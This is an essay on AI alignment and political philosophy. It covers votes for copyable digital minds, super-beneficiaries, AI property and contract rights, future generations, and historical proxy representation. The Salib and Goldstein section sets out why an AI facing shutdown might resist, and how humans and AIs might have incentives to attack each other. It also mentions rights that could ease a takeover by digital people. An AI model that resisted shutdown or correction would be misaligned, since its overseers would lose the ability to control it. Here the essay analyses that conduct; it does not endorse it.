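*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI whose mind works much like an ordinary adult's. Laws and economic arrangements shape her life, but she can't vote, own property or sign a contract. Others look after her well-being only when it suits their economic interests. The paper concludes that leaving her without a say plausibly wrongs her, because rational agents like her have a significant interest in influencing the arrangements they live under. An AI that aggregated values would have to guess what a hen thinks about space travel, but it could ask Emma and extrapolate from her answer as it would from a human's.

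Emma can feel, but a digital mind might qualify for a say without feelings. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from Rawls's later view that a full member of society needs two "moral powers". One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which involves understanding fair terms of cooperation and acting on them. The other is a capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so a system that felt nothing could in principle be a person with claims of its own. They don't think any current AI has these powers, and they think developers would probably have to build them in deliberately.

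Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask us to imagine a system that has both powers but no feelings, until an upgrade makes it as sentient as a shrimp. If only sentient beings can be persons, the upgrade turns something with the moral status of a chair into an equal citizen. They think this change in status is far too large for such a small upgrade. A defender of sentience could reply that the upgrade matters a great deal, because the system's life can now go well or badly for it. That would explain why the system becomes a moral patient but not why it gets a full say, since shrimp are presumably patients too and nobody treats them as equal citizens.

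Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour accepting artificial persons as persons and rethinking what everyone owes each other, without concluding that artificial persons should have the same rights as humans. One reason for the rethinking is that artificial persons would differ from us in what makes them one individual and in what they need to go on existing. These differences matter most when counting votes.

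### Seven doublings

Suppose a community has 100 voters, and one of them is a digital mind. It has 1% of the votes. Suppose also that every copy of it gets a vote and wants the same things, and that the number of other voters stays at 99.

| Doublings | Copies | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8 | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 | 39% |
| 7 | 128 | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91% |

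After n doublings the share is 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 99), which passes half at the seventh doubling. Even a single digital mind among eight billion humans would need only 33 doublings to outnumber them.

Each copy needs hardware, so the doubling can't go on forever. But Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people can keep building hardware as long as the minds earn enough to pay for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime.

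A weighted sum, which counts the strength of each wish, still lets a digital mind gain influence by being copied. Suppose the digital mind wants the community's spare electricity with a strength of 3, and each of 100 human voters opposes this with a strength of 2. Alone, it loses by 200 to 3, but 67 copies would win by 201 to 200, even though no copy wants the electricity more than the original did.

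Timing also matters under CEV. If the extrapolation base included every mind in existence when the AI started, anyone who knew the start date could fill the base with copies beforehand. Moret's version gives beings votes as they come into existence, so people could add votes by making copies at any time.

A company could train a mind that sincerely supports the company's interests and then run a million copies of it, each of which would vote honestly and without conspiring with the others. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that a society able to produce such loyal minds in bulk would have to change the rule of one person, one vote or control how people make new minds.

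### Super-beneficiaries

Copying is one of several ways digital minds could come to have very large claims on the world. Shulman and Bostrom use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far better than any human at turning resources into well-being. They prefer this term to Nozick's "utility monster", which they think could be offensive to the beings it describes.

A digital mind might need much less energy than a human. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. A mind on fast hardware might also live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Engineers could design minds that don't grow bored with pleasures as humans do, or whose pleasures are as intense as our worst pains. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could produce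 it by creating minds whose wishes are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish super-beneficiaries from "super-patients", whose interests would count for more because they had a higher moral status than humans. Many philosophers deny that any status could be higher than a human's. But a digital mind could be a super-beneficiary even if every being has equal status, because a resource that gives a human one good day might give the digital mind a good year.

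*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse efficiency with numbers. They list fast reproduction among the ways to become a super-beneficiary, but making a million copies of a mind doesn't make any of them better at turning electricity into happiness. The objection is correct and matters for deciding who should get the next unit of electricity, but it matters less for votes, because a large enough group of ordinary minds can win an election.

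The post also expresses doubt that the most intense pleasure can differ between conscious minds, and suggests that a mind that never tired of one pleasure might get stuck repeating it. These points weaken some of the arguments that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries, but not those based on low living costs or fast hardware.

Shulman and Bostrom show how quickly familiar principles cause problems. Suppose a state has a million units a year to spend on a basic income. With 100 citizens, each gets 10,000, and a human needs 5,000 to live. If 900 digital minds join on equal terms, each citizen gets 1,000 and the humans starve. The forum post replies that states already pay disabled people more because they need more, so the state could pay humans more than digital minds without discriminating unfairly. If a digital mind needs only 50 units, this would let the state support all the humans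 and 10,000 digital minds. But the 900 minds would pass that number after four doublings, and the state would then have to limit copying or leave someone without enough to live on.

If digital minds formed an enormous majority, the same democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over welfare payments and property law. Shulman and Bostrom warn that arguments for a special human privilege are similar to those people have used to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Humans could also argue that they owe more to members of their own community than to strangers. That would not exclude a digital mind that has worked in the town hall for ten years, whom the residents may know much better than they know humans on the other side of the world.

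### Whether it is apartheid to exclude the majority

Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to deny AIs a say simply because they would outvote everyone else. He compares this to apartheid South Africa, where the white minority disenfranchised the black majority. The majority's ability to outvote the minority did not justify this. But if AIs get a say and each copy counts equally, they could outvote everyone else. The designers may therefore have to choose between disenfranchising the AIs and, in effect, disenfranchising everyone else.

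The comparison is strongest for digital minds that already exist and have lives of their own. It is weaker for copies made to win a vote, because nobody created South Africa's black majority to win an election. But even copies made for that purpose have done nothing wrong. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a state might limit the political power of copies from illegal mass production, to reduce the incentive to make them. That might well work, but it resembles taking the vote away from someone because her parents broke a law about family size.

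A rule that stops people from making the copies avoids this unfairness, since it takes nothing from an existing mind. Shulman and Bostrom test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, states would surely limit how often they did it. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". Rules that we would accept for humans with these abilities are not obviously unfair to digital minds that have them.

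This test fits two principles that Shulman and Bostrom propose. If two beings function the same way and have the same conscious experience, neither what they are made of nor how they came to exist gives one a higher moral status. Equal status doesn't require equal treatment in every respect, so a limit on copying can apply to whoever can copy. A rule that denied votes to anything made of silicon would be harder to defend.

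### Four ways to count copies

The earlier community, with 99 other voters and one digital mind that may copy itself, allows a comparison of the main designs.

| Design | The digital mind's share of the votes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for every mind | 56% after seven doublings | The largest budget for hardware can win |
| One vote shared among all copies | 1%, however many copies there are | Copies that grow apart have hardly any say |
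| A limit of one extra copy | 2% | Somebody must inspect private computers |
| Protection without votes | 0% | A mind that can argue its case has no say |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest the second design when they write that someone who makes duplicates of themselves might have to share their vote with the duplicates. This design removes the political reward for copying, and it suits hour-old copies because they agree on nearly everything. Bostrom and Shulman add that copies could be more alike than you and your younger self, so they might reasonably share responsibilities and property too.

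Allocating votes among copies becomes difficult when the copies lead separate lives. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) describes a "fission-fusion monster", a humanlike mind that can divide and merge at will. If each part gets a full vote, the monster can gain votes by dividing just before an election. If all the parts share one vote, those that want to stay separate must accept a tiny fraction of a vote or merge again, which might be like death for them. If the monster divided into 128 copies, after twenty years one copy could have different friends, work and politics from the others but still have only 1/128 of a vote.

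A copy could earn a larger share as it grew apart from the others. This would reward anyone who made copies early and gave them varied lives, so the law would still need to limit the copies' combined share. Sharing also requires the maker to have a vote. A company has none, and it could evade a rule about copies by training a million slightly different minds that all supported it.

Limits on creating digital minds would also deal with the company. States could require permits for new minds, or require the maker to set aside enough money to meet each mind's needs. These limits would also stop copies from dominating a sum of welfare, which restricting votes would not do. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same conscious program contain twice as much experience as one, so each copy would add to that sum whether or not it voted.

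But limits are hard to enforce, because someone could make copies on any large enough private computer. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to monitor such machines, partly to prevent people from secretly creating and abusing minds. To protect privacy, they suggest using as inspector a digital mind that would report any crime it found and then lose its memory of everything else. People would have to trust the inspector, and every country with large data centres would have to take part.

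The last design gives digital minds strong protections but no vote. Bostrom and Shulman propose several such protections. Makers should design digital minds to spend nearly all their subjective time above the zero point of welfare, which is close to a rights floor. An AI that can give informed consent should not have to work without it. The largest AI organisations should appoint somebody to represent digital minds' interests. They should also store enough information about their most advanced systems to reconstruct them later, perhaps spending 0.1% of the systems' running costs on this.

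Storage is especially useful because it makes some mistakes reversible. If people had to restrict an AI for safety and later decided they had treated it unfairly, they could restore and compensate it. They could also give it a vote once they had worked out how to count copies. A stored mind can't benefit from anything in the meantime, though, and it depends on someone keeping the promise to restore it.

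It seems fairest to limit the creation of digital minds and give real votes to those that exist, with recent copies sharing votes. This approach treats the problem as how many minds there are, rather than what they are made of. If nobody can enforce the limits, designers would have a much stronger case for protecting digital minds without giving them votes, and Emma would have a legitimate complaint.

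### Building a friendly majority

Shulman and Bostrom prefer an outcome in which humans get a tiny share of resources that is still a large amount in absolute terms. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy run by digital minds could be so much richer than ours. According to the forum post, they don't explain how they reach the 90% figure. It presumably relies on extra wealth mattering less and less to people who already live extremely well.

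The harder part is keeping the bargain once one side has nearly all the votes and resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They ask whether it is wrong to engineer people's preferences this way, and many would object to doing it to human children. But programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and they might be able to add respect for humans without the inner conflict a child might suffer.

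Even if the plan is permissible, it makes humans as dependent on voters' goodwill as the hens in a society of hen lovers. Humans could still vote, but their votes alone could never win. The installed loyalty might also disappear when an AI extrapolated what the majority would want on reflection, and nobody would know until the AI ran the extrapolation. If the loyalty survived, the designers would have decided the outcome by choosing what the majority would want.

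### Property and contracts instead of votes

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving advanced AIs some rights that fall well short of a vote. Their main reason is to protect humans. They want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can.

The argument starts from present law, under which an AI company owns its system. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI can't achieve its goals if the company shuts it down, so it has a reason to resist. If a capable system resists, humans have a reason to act faster. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off with peace. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, since it already expects humans to switch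 it off.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a right not to be shut down would work as a remedy. Humans would lose about as much from this right as the AI would gain, and they could withdraw it later, so the AI would have little reason to trust them. Trade would benefit both sides. Humans might provide computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and each successful exchange would make the next one worth waiting for. Property rights and the right to sue support trade, because a contract is worth little to an AI if anyone can take its payment away.

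War is also wasteful. In one example, it destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 0.5 × 80% = 40%. Any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. Peace also allows trade, which creates wealth that a war would prevent.

The argument works only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to explain why they might. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to look after its servers even if it could do the job better, because humans don't run on chips. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy instead, because humans need energy to live and the AI would do better to take it and let them starve.

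Salib and Goldstein make no strong prediction about voting rights for AIs. Without votes, a future government could tax away everything AIs owned. But foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote often have secure property, because governments that taxed them too heavily would lose the benefits of their business. Salib and Goldstein are more definite that AIs should not have a right to reproduce without oversight, since copies that work together could make an attack worthwhile. They also oppose rights to self-improvement and broad privacy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly presents a case for property, contract and the right to sue, but warns that some rights could make it easier for digital people to take over.

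Foreign companies are a fair precedent for AIs with something to trade, but a poor one for a sentient subprogram that suffers inside a larger system and has nothing to sell. Contract rights would help it no more than they would help a hen, and basing its protection on trade would bring back the reciprocity test that excluded animals. To protect such a mind, the aggregation needs a term for its welfare or a floor below which its welfare must not fall. A rich AI, by contrast, could influence politics without voting by paying for campaigns.

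### What developers and legislatures have done

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, does not name a population whose wishes Claude should combine. Its strong default is that Claude's ethics should stay within what deep strands of human ethical tradition would recognise and endorse. It also includes the interests of non-human moral patients among the many things Claude should weigh. This gives hens some direct consideration, but no stated weight or guaranteed minimum.

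The constitution also commits Anthropic to seeking Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, though Anthropic still makes the decisions. Because Anthropic trains the models whose opinions it collects, their approval is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair. Bostrom and Shulman give a similar warning about AIs engineered to consent.

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they had about future models, but did not promise to act on them. Preserving the weights is close to the storage that Bostrom and Shulman recommend.

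OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Under the 2025 versions, models should not pursue goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and should treat the question of whether they are conscious as unsettled. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people, but no AIs, about how its models should behave, and changed parts of the document in response.

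The US states of Idaho and Utah ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022 and 2024, and both laws also exclude animals. A 2025 Ohio bill proposed to declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property, which would block the first step of Salib and Goldstein's plan. Declaring a system non-sentient by law doesn't affect whether it can suffer, and if Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, it doesn't settle whether the system could be a person either.

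## People who do not exist yet

CEV gives no vote to people who do not exist yet. A digital mind can object to its place in the formula, but someone born in 2300 will only be able to object to decisions the AI made long before.

A future person's wants seem easier to predict than a hen's. People in 2300 will probably want health, friends and some control over their lives, much as we do, whereas nobody knows what a hen would want after long reflection. But the AI's choices will affect which people are born, while a hen in the barn today is the same hen whichever farm the AI chooses.

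### Asking people whose existence is at stake

Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A large policy changes where people live, what work they do and whom they meet, so after a few generations almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* draws the awkward conclusion that a responsible environmental policy very probably makes no particular future person better off, because it brings different, better-off people into existence instead.

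The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a community that must either deplete its resources or conserve them. Depletion makes life slightly better for the next two centuries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the case. After that, life is much worse for a long time, though still worth living. Depletion seems wrong, but the people who live in the worse centuries would not have existed if the community had conserved, so it is hard to say whom depletion harms.

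Voting has the same difficulty, because future people may support whichever policy creates them. Suppose 1,000 people will live in the region in 2300 under either policy, with a welfare of 2 each after depletion or 10 each after conservation, and that nobody would exist under both. If the AI models the people who would live after depletion, many of them may favour depletion because they would not exist without it. If it models the people who would live after conservation, they may favour conservation for the same reason.

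A welfare term or a rights floor can avoid this, because neither has to follow the same individual from one option to the other. Under the welfare term, conservation scores 10,000 and depletion scores 2,000. A floor of 5 for whoever is alive in 2300 rules out depletion. But a total can also rise with the size of the population, so a third policy that produced 6,000 people with a welfare of 2 each would score 12,000 and beat conservation. In the extreme version, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, a huge population whose lives are barely worth living counts as better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. The floor rules out the third policy too, but a region with no people would also satisfy it.

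### Minds that are easy to please

Moret rejects as naive a rule that would include future people by giving a vote to everyone who would exist after an action. Under this rule, the AI would choose the action that best fulfilled the extrapolated wishes of the population it expected to result.

Suppose 100 people each want to keep a forest, with a strength of 5. The AI could instead clear the forest for a data centre that runs 1,000 digital minds, each of which wants only that a certain lamp stay lit, with a strength of 1. Keeping the forest fulfils 500 units of wishes. Building the data centre and keeping the lamp lit fulfils 1,000, so the AI builds it, although nobody wanted these minds to exist.

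The rule is circular because the action that the voters are supposed to determine also determines who the voters are. A government that could choose the electorate for the next election would have a similar advantage. This can happen without anyone seeking power, unlike when a company copies a loyal digital mind to gain votes. Moret describes the result as reward hacking, in which an AI scores well on its objective in a way its designers never intended.

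A plain sum of future welfare has the same weakness if the lamp-loving minds enjoy their lives. The AI could instead give no credit for creating contented beings, but count creating anyone whose welfare falls below a floor as a serious loss. It would then gain nothing by creating the lamp-loving minds, but it would gain nothing by creating future people either. An empty planet would be the surest way to avoid a loss, much as in Benatar's argument against having children. The reason to continue the human race would have to come from present voters' wish for descendants.

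Leaving the decision to present voters also has a drawback. Baum gives the example of "posthumans", people whom technology has changed so much that they are no longer ordinary humans. Humanity might prefer to stay as it is, and he cites a poll in which most Americans opposed several kinds of enhancement. If posthumans have no standing in advance, they may never exist. Giving them standing would let the AI balance their desire to exist against humans' desire to remain human. But their never existing probably wouldn't wrong anybody, since a posthuman who never exists has no life that could have gone better. Giving weight to a merely possible being's desire to exist would also mean counting the lamp minds again.

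### Voting from the moment of existence

Under Moret's own rule, the AI always does what best fulfils the coherent extrapolated volition of the sentient beings who exist at the time. After each action it checks whether any new beings exist, adds them to the base and decides again. The lamp minds have no influence over whether they are created, so the AI would keep the forest, by 500 to nothing.

Moret argues that present voters would not misuse their control over who comes next. Their extrapolated volitions reflect what they would want if they understood the rule, including that every new mind gains influence, so they would not want to create large numbers of minds with worthless wishes. This is plausible when the new minds would hurt everyone already voting, but less so when they would help some of those voters. Moret's rule therefore still needs a limit on creating minds for their votes.

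The rule protects new beings well against harms that the AI can stop, such as continuing pain, but much less against decisions that nobody can undo. Suppose the present population uses up an underground reservoir that took thousands of years to fill. People born afterwards will have full votes, and they may all want the water back, but the AI can't refill the reservoir. The same problem arises with an extinct species, or with a digital mind whose makers gave it desires that it can't satisfy and doesn't want to lose.

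The prospect of future votes could even encourage present voters to act sooner. If they want to flood a valley and expect the next generation to vote to keep it, they have a reason to flood it now. They might also ask the AI to stop admitting new voters. A designer who adopts Moret's rule would have to prevent present voters from controlling who is admitted later. Even then, only the present voters' concern for future people would protect the valley.

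### How far concern for the future reaches

Gabriel observes that an AI aligned with present people's preferences will look after future people if present people care about them or have a stake in their welfare. He expects these reasons to weaken the further in the future those people live. He would rather base concern for future people on their own value, whether or not anyone alive today feels attached to them.

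How much future people count depends heavily on the discount rate. If present voters discount the future at 1% a year, a person in 2300 counts about a fifteenth as much as a person today, and at 3% she counts about 1/3,300 as much. Baum reports that 41 studies of how people value the future found rates ranging from −6%, which makes later gains more important than present ones, to infinity, which makes later gains worthless. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers asked the question, so the weight an AI gives to people in 2300 could depend on which method its designer chooses.

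Extrapolation should correct some of this. People often delay saving for a pension and later wish they hadn't, and more reflection would presumably remove that sort of impatience. But caring more about your grandchildren than about strangers in 2300 is not obviously a mistake, and many people might still do so after reflecting for as long as they liked.

### Five players and a shared pool

Laboratory games give some evidence about what people will do for successors who can neither vote nor repay them. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five players a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If a group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

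When the players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. Of the 18 that continued to a second group, only four had refilled, and none was still available to a fourth group. A single greedy player can ruin a pool, because four players who take 10 units and one who takes 20 use 60 in total.

In another 20 pools, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median vote. If three players vote for 10 and two for 20, everyone gets 10 and the pool refills. All 20 pools survived until their games ended. Voting also raised the share of players who asked for no more than 10 units to 88%. Hauser and colleagues think this is because many people will make a sacrifice for the future if they know that others can't take advantage of it.

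Most of the benefit disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five players and the other two could take what they liked. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players. This is encouraging for an AI powerful enough to carry out a collective decision, since nobody could quietly take more than the agreed amount.

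Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the test with 415 online participants and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 87.5% of the time with voting and 16.7% without it. When players knew only that the limit lay somewhere between 30 and 50, the figures were 84.6% and 23.1%. To isolate the effect of the counting rule, Balmford and colleagues applied the median to the decisions of people who hadn't voted. With a known limit, this raised the simulated success rate only from 19% to 33%, while real voting reached 90%, so most of the improvement came from people choosing differently when they voted.

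These results support Yudkowsky's hope that voters will protect those who have no vote, at least when most voters already want to. But taking the median vote does not protect them from a selfish majority. If only 40% of players wanted to take a fair share, a random group of five would have a fair-minded majority about 32% of the time, and an electorate of billions would almost never have one. The sacrifice was also small. In the later experiment, each unit was worth five cents, so a player who took 8 units instead of 20 gave up 60 cents. Preserving the climate or a reservoir costs much more, and the people who benefit may live centuries later rather than in the next round.

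### One negotiator for the future

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tried giving future generations a spokesperson. Students at a Japanese university were put in groups of three, each representing a generation, and had ten minutes to choose between two options. Option A gave the group 3,600 yen to divide, and option B gave it 2,700. If they chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group. If they chose B, the amounts stayed the same.

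Without a spokesperson, 7 of 25 groups (28%) chose B. In other groups, one of the three students had instructions to negotiate for the groups that would follow, though that student's own pay came from the present group's share. Of these 35 groups, 21 (60%) chose B. The spokespeople also seem to have persuaded some of their partners, just over half of whom ended up supporting B, compared with 28% of students in groups without a spokesperson.

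The effect came from groups in which a questionnaire did not class every member as "prosocial", meaning inclined to care about other people's outcomes. Among these, 13 of the 21 groups with a spokesperson chose B, compared with none of the nine without one. When all three members were prosocial, the spokesperson made little difference. A proxy therefore seems most useful when some voters are not prosocial, which is also when relying on the voters is most dangerous.

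However, proxies were not always faithful. Of the 33 whose final opinion was clear, ten favoured option A, which paid them more. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt unusual pressure to do what their professors seemed to want, and that participants could see the "future generation" sitting in the waiting room. The 60 decisions are also weaker evidence than 60 independent decisions would be, because they came from only 12 chains and each group knew what earlier groups in its chain had chosen.

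Later studies have had mixed results. *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that people in Taiwan who were asked to imagine future generations were 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax in a survey, though nobody had to pay one. It also describes research in Bangladesh in which a spokesperson helped in rural areas but had little effect in cities, and another study in which imagining future people did not make participants more willing to donate to environmental groups.

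### Offices that speak for future generations

Several countries have created public offices to represent future people. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001, led by a former judge, Shlomo Shoham. He could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills in fields such as health, education and the environment, though not defence. He had no veto, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion, and a government in a hurry to pass a bill might negotiate rather than wait. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later abolished the office.

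Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp as its first ombudsman for future generations in 2008. He investigated complaints, could take part in court cases and could seek to suspend official decisions that threatened serious environmental damage, but he could not stop parliament from passing a law. In 2012, Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into one office, and the ombudsman for future generations became a deputy who generally has to ask the chief ombudsman to act.

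Wales has a weaker office. Under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, a commissioner advises public bodies, reviews their decisions and makes recommendations, but can't block anything. A body must publish its response to a recommendation and follow it unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to meet its goals. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government cancelled the road in 2019 because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Her objections may have helped, but nobody can separate their influence from that of the cost. Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023.

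The two offices that could delay decisions lost their independence or disappeared, while the one that could only advise continued after its first holder left. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's reform affected other ombudsmen too. Still, all three offices depended on legislatures elected by present voters, and if an office annoys legislators, the future people it represents can't vote to defend it.

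Designers could protect a proxy inside an AI from this kind of dismissal, but they would also have to ensure it represented future people accurately. Baum points out that nobody can survey, observe or scan people who don't exist yet, and that there could be so many of them that small differences in how a proxy estimates their wishes would change the whole result. A proxy would be more reliable if it defended only what almost any future population would want, such as clean water and the freedom to change course, because it would not need to know which people will exist.

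The proxy's most useful power would be to delay irreversible decisions, because Moret's rule leaves those to present voters. The power would need a time limit. There will always be people who haven't been born yet, so a proxy that could delay a decision until everyone affected had a vote could delay it for ever.

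## Groups protected in law before they could vote

The case for commissioners for future generations rests on the idea that people can safely leave politics to others who look after their interests. Eighteenth-century British politicians called this virtual representation. In 1765, defenders of a new tax on the American colonies argued that the colonists needed no seats in Parliament. They pointed out that Manchester had no MP and most people in Britain had no vote, and claimed that Parliament acted for all of them anyway.

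Edmund Burke, an Irish-born politician and writer, gave a more careful account of virtual representation in *A Letter to Sir Hercules Langrishe on the Catholics of Ireland* (1792). He said it requires "a communion of interests, and a sympathy in feelings and desires" between the people who act and the people they act for. He thought it often worked better than elections, because voters can choose badly but are seldom wrong about what they have in common. But he thought it would not last "if it has not a substratum in the actual". He believed some members of the group needed real dealings with politicians, so that each side would know the other and owe it something.

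Irish Catholics, about two-thirds of the population by Burke's estimate, had no vote and no such dealings. Protestants, whom he called "an adverse description", held power over them. By Burke's account, the authorities in the 1760s treated local disorder among poor Catholics as a conspiracy against the state, and parliamentary candidates had no reason to object on behalf of people who could not vote for them. He writes that after a 1768 Act made elections more frequent, Catholics also lost farms, because some landlords would not let land to them when a Protestant tenant could bring the landlord a vote. Burke wanted only a limited, property-based vote for Catholics, which they got in 1793.

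Hens share some interests with voters, such as keeping disease out of the barn, but not cheap eggs. They deal with politicians only through people who care about them. A hen's proxy fits the looser version of virtual representation that *The Avatars of virtual representation* (Parvu, 2010) attributes to later theorists. They kept Burke's idea of a representative whom the represented did not elect, but dropped his belief in fixed interests and a natural ruling class.

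### The Mills and their critics

In his essay "Government" (1820), the philosopher James Mill argued that people with power over others will use it for their own benefit, so the voters must share the interests of the whole community. But he also wrote that anyone whose interests are clearly included in someone else's "may be struck off without inconvenience" (reproduced in Liberty Fund's *James Mill on Women and Representative Government*). He thought parents covered their children's interests, and fathers or husbands covered those of almost all women.

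William Thompson replied with a book, *Appeal of One Half the Human Race* (1825). Only his name is on the title page, but *Feminist Political Theory without Apology* (2020) treats the book as the joint work of Thompson and Anna Doyle Wheeler, another Irish-born socialist. They pointed out that some women have neither a father nor a husband, so no man's interests include theirs. An adult daughter may want independence that her father doesn't want to give her. A wife was in the worst position, because the law gave her husband control of her property and much of her life, and Mill's own theory of power implied that her husband would use that control for himself.

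Thomas Babington Macaulay, a politician and historian who opposed universal suffrage, found the same contradiction. In an 1829 essay reprinted in *The Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches of Lord Macaulay*, he conceded that a respectable Englishman's interests might match his wife's, but only because such a man enjoys being loved as well as obeyed. If affection can restrain a husband, it might also restrain a king or an aristocrat, and Mill would lose his main argument for giving more men the vote. If it can't, women need the vote at least as much as men do. Moret's question about an AI that extrapolates only men raises the same difficulty.

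James Mill's son, John Stuart, rejected his father's exception. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he explained how a group without votes can suffer even under well-meaning rulers. He thought the MPs of his day sincerely wanted to help working people and gave up a good deal of money to do so. Yet hardly any leading member of either House doubted that employers were in the right about strikes, and Mill thought the workers' case was much better than they realised. He concluded that "the interest of the excluded is always in danger of being overlooked", and that when others do look at it, they see it differently from the people it concerns.

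Part of the trouble, Mill argues, is that politicians have to attend to voters and have little time left for "anything which they can with impunity disregard". A superintelligence would have enough time, but that alone would not help a hen if the superintelligence's objective gave her no weight. More attention also would not settle how to weigh hens' interests against those of people who want cheap eggs, a conflict closer to Mill's example of the strikes.

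Mill himself would have denied the vote to people who could not read, write and do simple arithmetic, to those who paid no taxes, and to anyone who had received poor relief in the previous five years. He argued that someone living on other people's money has no claim to help himself to more of it. But few people had more at stake in the laws on poor relief than those who depended on it, and by Mill's own reasoning MPs would be likely to overlook them. He also thought people's interests are secure only when those people are able and willing to stand up for them. If the same is true of animals, their interests can never be secure, because they will never be able to do this.

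### Abolition in 1833

In 1823, the British government asked the colonial assemblies to treat enslaved people less harshly, for example by forbidding owners to whip women. Planters dominated the assemblies' electorates, and the assemblies did very little. Trinidad had no assembly, so the government could impose its own rules there. It appointed a Protector of Slaves, a kind of official proxy, to hear complaints.

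Ten years later, Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act, which covered about 800,000 people in most of the empire. More than a million people had signed petitions for abolition, including many women and working men who could not vote. The Reform Act of 1832 had also removed some of the parliamentary seats held by the planters' allies. At the end of 1831, as many as 60,000 enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica. The authorities killed hundreds, and the revolt helped convince politicians in London that keeping slavery would be dangerous.

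The government paid the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its usual annual spending, and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Most of those people also had to keep working unpaid for their former owners for much of the week, under a system called apprenticeship. Magistrates sent from Britain were supposed to prevent abuses, but floggings continued. After another campaign, apprenticeship ended in 1838, two years early for field workers.

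Legal freedom lasted, so the Act succeeded in its main purpose. Compensation helped because a few owners stood to lose a lot, and the government could buy them off by spreading the cost thinly over many taxpayers, most of whom owned no slaves. That would be harder in the hen example, where every voter loses from roomy farming and there is nobody else to pay them.

### Children in the mills

The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine. Children aged nine to twelve could work at most 48 hours a week, and those aged thirteen to seventeen at most 69. The younger group also had to have two hours of schooling a day.

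Earlier Acts had also set limits, but had left enforcement to local magistrates and volunteers, who did little. The 1833 Act created four paid government inspectors with the power to enter mills. They and their few assistants could not watch thousands of mills closely, and local magistrates often imposed small fines on the employers they convicted. But the inspectors did not depend on mill owners for their jobs, and their published reports gave later reformers evidence.

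The children had powerful allies. Tory landowners and clergymen campaigned for them, as did adult mill workers, who hoped that shorter hours for children would force the mills to close earlier for everyone. Most voters owned no mills, so they lost little from the law. The children's parents lost more, since many of them needed the wages. Britain had no national birth registration until 1837, so doctors often had to judge a child's age by appearance, and some parents overstated their children's ages to get them work. This gives little support to James Mill's belief that parents' interests include those of their children, though the parents were often too poor to have much choice.

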